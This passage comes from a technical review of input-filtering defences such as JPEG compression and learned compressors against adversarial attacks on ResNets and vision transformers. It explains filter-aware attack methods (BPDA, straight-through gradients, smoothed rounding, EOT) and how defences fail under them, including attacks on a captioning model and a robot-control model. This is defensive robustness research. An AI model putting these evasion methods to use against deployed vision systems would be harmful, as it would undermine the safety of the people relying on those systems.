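- Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 92.2 percent at ε = 4 to 93.7 percent at ε = 12, while the transformer's fell from 86.5 to 82.3 percent.
- DeepFool, which has no fixed budget, still failed on 44 percent of images for ResNet50 and 17 percent for the transformer.
- Ten-step iFGSM at ε = 4 and above failed on slightly more images for ResNet50 than for the transformer.

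Images on which the attack failed can account for only 2.4 points of ResNet50's 97.1 percent accuracy after JPEG compression at ε = 12. But the attack may have only just succeeded on many others, which would make JPEG look more effective on the ResNet than it is.

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier*, which also used PyTorch weights, gives a further hint about the effect of training. PGD left ResNet-18 with only 0.01 percent accuracy, compared with nearly 10 percent for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 80.1 percent is consistent with the newer training recipe, and ResNet-18 is not on PyTorch's original list of retrained networks. However, the smaller network may be easier to fool because of its size, and the distortion reported for these attacks is larger than their stated budgets allow.

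Label smoothing may not explain the difference between the two networks, because DeiT's original recipe also includes it. The JPEG sweep on Imagenette also suggests that the attack on the ResNet was not very weak. After compression at Q = 95, ResNet50 still misclassified most images at ε = 4 and above. If most attacked images had been just past the decision boundary, even this light compression should have restored the correct classifications, as JPEG at Q = 100 did for Carlini-Wagner images in the SHIELD tests.

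JPEG compression also worked well for SHIELD's ResNet-v2 50 in 2018, before this recipe existed. Weak attacks could therefore have widened the gap on Imagenette, but they probably did not create the ResNet's advantage.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, how ViTs compared with ResNets depended on whether the attack was FGSM or PGD, even without a filter. A test of filters should therefore include attacks of several strengths.

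### The missing controlled test

A first test would require no training. PyTorch offers ResNet50 weights from the old and new training recipes, and ViT-B/16 weights trained from scratch and with extra pretraining, both at a 224-pixel input size. Running the same PGD attack and JPEG settings on all four would show how much recovery changes with the recipe for ResNet50 and with pretraining for ViT-B/16. If ResNet50 recovered far fewer images with the old weights than with the new ones, much of the gap in the 2025 tests would be due to training.

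The full experiment would train several networks of each kind on ImageNet alone. ResNet-50, DeiT-S and T2T-ViT-14 would be a good core set because they are similar in size, and adding a VGG-type network and MobileNetV2 would show how much CNNs vary. A training recipe designed for one family can harm another, so the experiment would train each network twice, once with a CNN recipe and once with a transformer recipe. Comparing different networks trained with the same recipe would measure the effect of architecture, and comparing the two versions of each network would measure the effect of training.

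Each combination also needs several runs, since random starting weights alone can change the result. Shao, Ren and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s for each of their frequency conditions and kept everything else the same. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) studied 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in training, some trained on attacked images. Testing models like these on JPEG-compressed inputs would show how much recovery can vary when the architecture is fixed. If it varied by only a few points, training would be an unlikely explanation for a 62-point gap.

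The attacks should be matched in depth as well as in budget. Depth should be measured relative to the clean margin, as d/m₀, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles its raw margins but changes neither its predictions nor this ratio. If every attack stopped when d reached half the clean margin, a filter would have to cancel more than a third of the drop in margin to restore the correct prediction on any network. Networks that are harder to fool would then receive larger perturbations, so researchers should report perturbation sizes and repeat the test at a fixed budget. They should also use restarts and several step sizes to detect gradient masking.

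Each network would then be tested with JPEG compression from Q = 95 down to Q = 5, Gaussian blurs of several widths, and median filters of at least two sizes. Recording accuracy on filtered clean images would allow the networks to be compared at filter strengths that reduce their clean accuracy equally. If the gap closed when the attacks had equal depth, overshoot would be the cause. If it closed only between networks trained with the same recipe, training would be the cause. A gap that remained in both comparisons and separated the CNNs from the plain transformers would be strong evidence that architecture was the cause. If VGG or MobileNetV2 behaved like the transformers, the explanation would have to be some property that not all CNNs share.

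## Whether the difference survives an attacker who knows about the filter

In the side-by-side tests, the attacker computed a perturbation on the bare classifier, and the filter then damaged it. Someone who knows about the filter has no reason to work that way. A filter g followed by a classifier f is simply another classifier, f(g(x)), and PGD can attack it like any other:

maximise J(f(g(x + δ)), y) subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

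The search now favours perturbations that still work after filtering.

A fixed filter would still protect the classifier if it removed every harmful perturbation within the budget, but JPEG falls far short of that. At Q = 25, a perturbation with ε = 4 can still make 20 of the 64 brightness coefficients in a flat block nonzero. A 224×224 image has 784 blocks, which leaves the attacker more than 15,000 of these coefficients to use.

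Rounding can even help the attacker. At Q = 25, JPEG rounds the coefficient for a block's average brightness to a multiple of 32. Brightening a flat mid-grey block by 2.1 grey levels raises that coefficient from 0 to 16.8, which JPEG rounds up to 32, so the decoded block is 4 levels brighter. An attacker who knows the quantisation table can choose changes just large enough to be rounded up.

### Getting a gradient through the filter

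By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is the gradient at the filtered image multiplied by the derivative of the filter. A Gaussian blur is linear, so gradients pass through it exactly. JPEG is harder to attack because it includes a rounding step, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. This leaves PGD with no direction to move in, which is another case of gradient masking.

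Shin and Song got round this in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017) by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation:

r(z) = ⌊z⌉ + (z − ⌊z⌉)³,

where ⌊z⌉ is the nearest whole number to z. At z = 2.1 this function has a slope of 0.03, and at z = 2.4 a slope of 0.48. The gradient is therefore largest for coefficients that are about to tip over into the next step, where a small push makes the most difference. As Räber and colleagues summarise the result, perturbations computed this way can persist through compression and decompression.

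Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed in 2018, works for filters that have no convenient smooth version. The attacker runs the real filter g forwards but uses the derivative of a stand-in ĝ on the way back:

∇ₓ J(f(g(x)), y) ≈ (∂ĝ/∂x)ᵀ ∇_z J(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

The simplest stand-in is ĝ(x) = x. The attacker filters the current image, computes the gradient at the filtered image, and applies the step to the unfiltered one. This "straight-through" method is reasonable for JPEG because a compressed image looks much like the original, and the attacker only needs to be able to run the filter. A more elaborate method trains a small neural network to imitate the filter and takes gradients through that network.

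Some defences choose the filter at random, as SHIELD did with its random quality for each block. A perturbation tuned to one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore maximises the average loss over the possible filters t:

maximise E_t[J(f(t(x + δ)), y)].

In practice, an attacker using expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over several random draws of the transformation. JPEG at a fixed quality, Gaussian blur and median smoothing contain no randomness, so an attack on one of them doesn't need EOT. EOT can also produce a single perturbation meant to remain effective after any of several different filters, and the 2021 comparison used it for this purpose.

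### One perturbation against five filters

Aldahdooh and colleagues repeated their PGD attack at ε = 4 using an EOT version, which optimised each perturbation over median smoothing, non-local means, total variation minimisation, JPEG, and cropping and rescaling together. They then applied each filter separately. The error after JPEG was 94.8 percent for ViT-B/16 and 85.4 percent for ResNet50, and after median smoothing it was 97.9 and 95.7 percent. The table gives these results as recovery rates, in percent, alongside the JPEG results under the ordinary attack.

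| Network | JPEG, ordinary attack | JPEG, EOT | Median, EOT | Non-local means, EOT | Total variation, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| ViT-Res-16 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 75.0 | 22.6 | 3.2 | 22.9 | 12.6 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 76.1 | 29.9 | 5.4 | 34.0 | 17.9 |
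| TNT-S | 61.6 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 21.2 | 8.9 |
| ResNet50 | 72.1 | 14.6 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| ResNeXt50 | 77.5 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 12.8 |
| VGG16 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

ResNet50's lead over ViT-B/16 after JPEG fell from 62 points to 9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. After median smoothing, it fell from 36 points to 2. Almost all of the decline came from ResNet50, which lost 57 points with JPEG, while ViT-B/16 had fewer than 10 to lose.

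The remaining differences in recovery rate don't separate convolutional networks from transformers. T2T-ViT-24 had the highest recovery rate with every filter in the table, and VGG16 did no better than ViT-B/16 with JPEG. ViT-Res-16, which had recovered 42 percent of its images, fell below the plain transformers.

These figures probably make the filters look more effective than they are. An attacker doesn't need one perturbation that works against all five, and a perturbation made for JPEG alone should beat JPEG more often. The cropping results support this. On nine of the ten networks, the EOT attack did worse against cropping than the ordinary attack, which ignored cropping. For example, ResNet50's error after cropping was 86.8 percent under the ordinary attack and 79.4 percent under EOT.

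Aldahdooh and colleagues also don't explain how they obtained gradients through JPEG's rounding or the two denoisers. They mention BPDA as a way past such filters, but describe only EOT as their own attack, and EOT's averaging over filters doesn't solve that problem. If their gradients were poor, the attack may have been weaker on some networks than on others, which could easily produce a 9-point difference.

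### Attacking each compressor directly

The Imagenette study avoids both problems. Räber and colleagues used a differentiable version of JPEG as the defence itself, so the attacker had the true gradient of the filter in use. The two learned compressors, ELIC and HiFiC, are neural networks, so the attacker can differentiate them too. The attack was ten-step iFGSM. The bracketed figures in the table are accuracy with the filter minus accuracy without it under the same budget. All figures come from the paper's appendix.

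| Filter and network | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet50 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| None, ViT-B/16 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| JPEG, ResNet50 | 29.0 (+22.5) | 21.0 (+17.0) | 16.8 (+14.4) |
| JPEG, ViT-B/16 | 11.4 (+7.9) | 4.1 (+3.5) | 1.8 (+1.6) |
| ELIC, ResNet50 | 53.8 (+47.3) | 29.3 (+25.3) | 17.8 (+15.4) |
| ELIC, ViT-B/16 | 50.0 (+46.5) | 19.6 (+19.0) | 8.6 (+8.4) |
| HiFiC, ResNet50 | 37.9 (+31.4) | 20.1 (+16.1) | 12.5 (+10.1) |
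| HiFiC, ViT-B/16 | 26.2 (+22.7) | 8.0 (+7.4) | 3.6 (+3.4) |

JPEG still adds several times as much accuracy for ResNet50 as for the transformer, but neither network has a usable defence. At ε = 12, the gap between them shrinks from 71 points under the unaware attack to 15 under the aware one. At ε = 4, it grows from 10 points to 18, because JPEG protected both networks well against the unaware attack at that budget.

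ELIC helps both networks almost equally at ε = 4, but it helps the ResNet more at larger budgets. HiFiC, which closed the gap between the networks under the unaware attack, is the weaker of the two learned compressors against an attacker who knows about the filter.

Heavier compression no longer protects the transformer either. At ε = 8, JPEG at Q = 10 had raised its accuracy to 92.5 percent when the attacker ignored the filter. When the attacker computes gradients through JPEG, accuracy at the same setting is 4.8 percent, the transformer's best result at any of the eight qualities. ResNet50's best is 21.8 percent, at Q = 15. The stronger filters had worked because the attack relied on patterns that the filters removed.

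Which network keeps more accuracy also depends on the attack. When the Carlini-Wagner attack used gradients through JPEG, ResNet50 kept 28.1 percent accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 26.4 percent. Under DeepFool, when only perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 16 were counted, ResNet50 kept 40.6 percent and ViT-B/16 kept 68.4 percent.

### More determined attacks on ImageNet

In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues retested their own earlier defence with stronger attacks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after JPEG compression, in percent. "BPDA" is the better of two versions of that attack, one using a straight-through gradient and the other a trained approximation of the compressor.

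| Attack | ResNet50, ε = 4 | ViT-B/16, ε = 4 | ResNet50, ε = 8 | ViT-B/16, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores JPEG | 65.7 | 36.9 | 60.8 | 15.3 |
| Gradients through a smoothed JPEG | 8.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| BPDA | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The 29-point gap at ε = 4 shrinks to 4 points, and at ε = 8 there is almost nothing left to compare. Most of these attacks took only ten steps. With 400 steps through the smoothed JPEG, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 0.26 percent at ε = 4 and 1.44 percent at ε = 2. The ResNet's remaining advantage on Imagenette may therefore be due in good part to the attack stopping early, especially since several of the unfiltered results there already looked like gradient masking.

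The same study shows that a single "white-box" attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When PGD used gradients through Hyperprior, a learned compressor, ResNet50 kept 78.8 percent accuracy at ε = 4, about the same as on clean images. The attack worked just as well with random numbers in place of those gradients, so they evidently contained no useful information. An attack that ignored the compressor reduced accuracy to 48.8 percent, and BPDA with an imitation network reduced it to 1.0 percent.

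Repeated JPEG compression failed for the same reason. The Imagenette study had recommended it because five passes raised ResNet50's accuracy above 90 percent at ε = 8, even when the attacker computed gradients through all five. *Keep It Real* tested 50 passes on ImageNet. Accuracy was 67.9 percent when the attacker computed gradients through all 50, but 7.1 percent when the attacker computed them through only one, close to the 5.5 percent for ordinary single-pass JPEG. The clearest sign of masking came from a control with no defence. Accuracy was still 78.9 percent when the attacker computed gradients through 25 passes and the classifier received the uncompressed image, so the attack had failed because of how the gradients were computed, not because compression protected the classifier.

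This experiment also shows that the attacker doesn't have to know the defence exactly. An attack using a rough model of it, with one pass instead of 50, worked much better than one using a faithful model.

### Compressors that invent detail

Räber and colleagues argue that compressors with high "realism", which invent plausible texture as HiFiC does, offer some genuine resistance. They tested this with CRDR, a learned compressor with an adjustable realism setting. At ε = 4, the strongest of their attacks left ResNet50 with 16.3 percent accuracy at low realism and 34.5 percent at high realism, and ViT-B/16 with 14.4 and 27.3 percent.

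Part of this comes from better accuracy on clean images, which for ResNet50 is 62 percent at high realism and 46 percent at low. But ResNet50 also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy at high realism. After 400 attack steps at ε = 4, its accuracy was 19.2 percent at high realism and 7.7 percent at low, or 31 and 17 percent of its clean accuracy. In the same series of tests, ten steps had left 36.1 percent at high realism, so nearly half of the apparent protection disappeared when the attacker used more steps. At ε = 8, the drop was from 24.4 to 6.5 percent.

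The transformer again does better than ResNet50 on clean images but worse under attack. With high-realism CRDR, it scores 68.8 percent on clean images and keeps 40 percent of that accuracy at ε = 4, while ResNet50 keeps 56 percent of its own. The two are much closer with ELIC, at 14.1 and 16.4 percent. No published test uses the 400-step attack on both networks, so it isn't clear how much of the CRDR gap would remain.

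Diffusion purifiers are also highly realistic, but so slow that few people have attacked them thoroughly. Räber and colleagues ran a 100-step attack with EOT on one such purifier at ε = 8, starting from 64 correctly classified images, and estimated its accuracy under attack at about 20 percent. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards. The computing time required is some deterrent to attackers, but it is little indication of how many adversarial examples exist.

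### When compression comes before the attack

A filter can only remove a perturbation that is already in the image. If a website compresses a photograph and the attacker then alters the compressed copy, the classifier receives g(x) + δ, with δ intact. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* studies this order and argues that compression makes the attack easier by bringing the clean image closer to the decision boundary. The table shows the paper's ImageNet accuracies in percent.

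| Network | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.5 | 32.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.8 | 33.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

ResNet-50 and the two transformers end up within about a point of each other. This difference is much smaller than the gap in the filter tests, as one would expect when no filter acts on the perturbation.

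These numbers give weaker support to the claim that compression amplifies attacks. The text describes the budgets as identical, but the listed default settings give the attacks on compressed images twice the budget for FGSM and about two and a half times the budget for PGD, as well as ten PGD steps instead of five. A stronger attack would lower accuracy with or without compression. A separate test on CIFAR-100 with equal stated budgets found a real but much smaller effect. Compressing the images first lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM from 42.1 to 38.2 percent at ε = 0.02 on 0-to-1 pixel values, and under PGD from 28.5 to 22.1 percent.

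The paper also tests the reverse order on CIFAR-100, though only for ResNets. Compressing images after an FGSM attack raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.4 to 45.9 percent, which is the usual result when the attacker ignores the filter. An operator who receives images that other services have already compressed would have to compress them again to get this benefit, and an attacker could plan for that too.

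### What the filters are still good for

The large gap between ResNets and plain transformers matters mainly against attackers who don't model the filter, such as those who reuse old adversarial images or computed their attack before the operator added JPEG. Against them, compression can still restore most predictions, although a ViT needs stronger compression than a ResNet. Keeping the filter secret gives little protection, since an attacker can guess that an image pipeline contains JPEG and needs only an approximation of the filter.

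Recent work has tested the JPEG defence on larger systems that contain vision transformers. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) perturbed images so that a captioning system built on ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and sound in a common form, would describe an object of the attacker's choice. The perturbation budget was large, at 32 grey levels. Mild compression, at Q = 75, lowered the attack's best success rate from 56 to 35 percent, so the transformer remained exposed even though the attack did not account for JPEG.

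Tae and Lee (2026), whose paper shares the title *DRIFT* with Guesmi and Shafique's, attacked π0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images. They placed a small adversarial patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's view, which made the robot fail nearly every task it could otherwise complete. JPEG at Q = 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2 percent. When they included JPEG in the optimisation, the rate rose to 28.7 percent, still far below the rate without compression. They therefore regard JPEG as a simple mitigation. However, they report only one attack that accounts for JPEG, and in the ImageNet tests the first such attack was rarely the strongest. Neither this study nor *GapAttack* includes a convolutional network for comparison.

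Adversarial training is now the standard alternative to filtering for both families when the attacker knows the defence. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues left it out because they thought a ViT might need more data or longer training for a fair comparison with CNNs. By August 2025, the best ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, included both ConvNeXt and Swin networks, most of them adversarially trained. Räber and colleagues ran PGD on the top eleven. At ε = 4, these models kept between 58 and 71 percent accuracy, compared with at most 5 percent for an ordinary ResNet50 or ViT-B/16 with JPEG compression under the strongest attack.

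In this setting, transformers do at least as well as convolutional networks. The list includes three pairs of a Swin and a ConvNeXt of the same size class from the same research group, and Swin leads by 1 to 3 points in each. Swin is not a plain ViT, but Bai and colleagues had already found in a matched comparison that DeiT-S did as well as a ResNet-50 after adversarial training.

Adversarial training requires the operator to retrain the network or find one already trained this way. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and it may not protect against other kinds of attack. Adding a filter doesn't help. When Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of the eleven RobustBench models, all of them lost accuracy, both on clean images and at every attack budget. The best Swin fell from 65.1 to 60.2 percent at ε = 4, possibly because the compression removed details that the network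 had learned to rely on.
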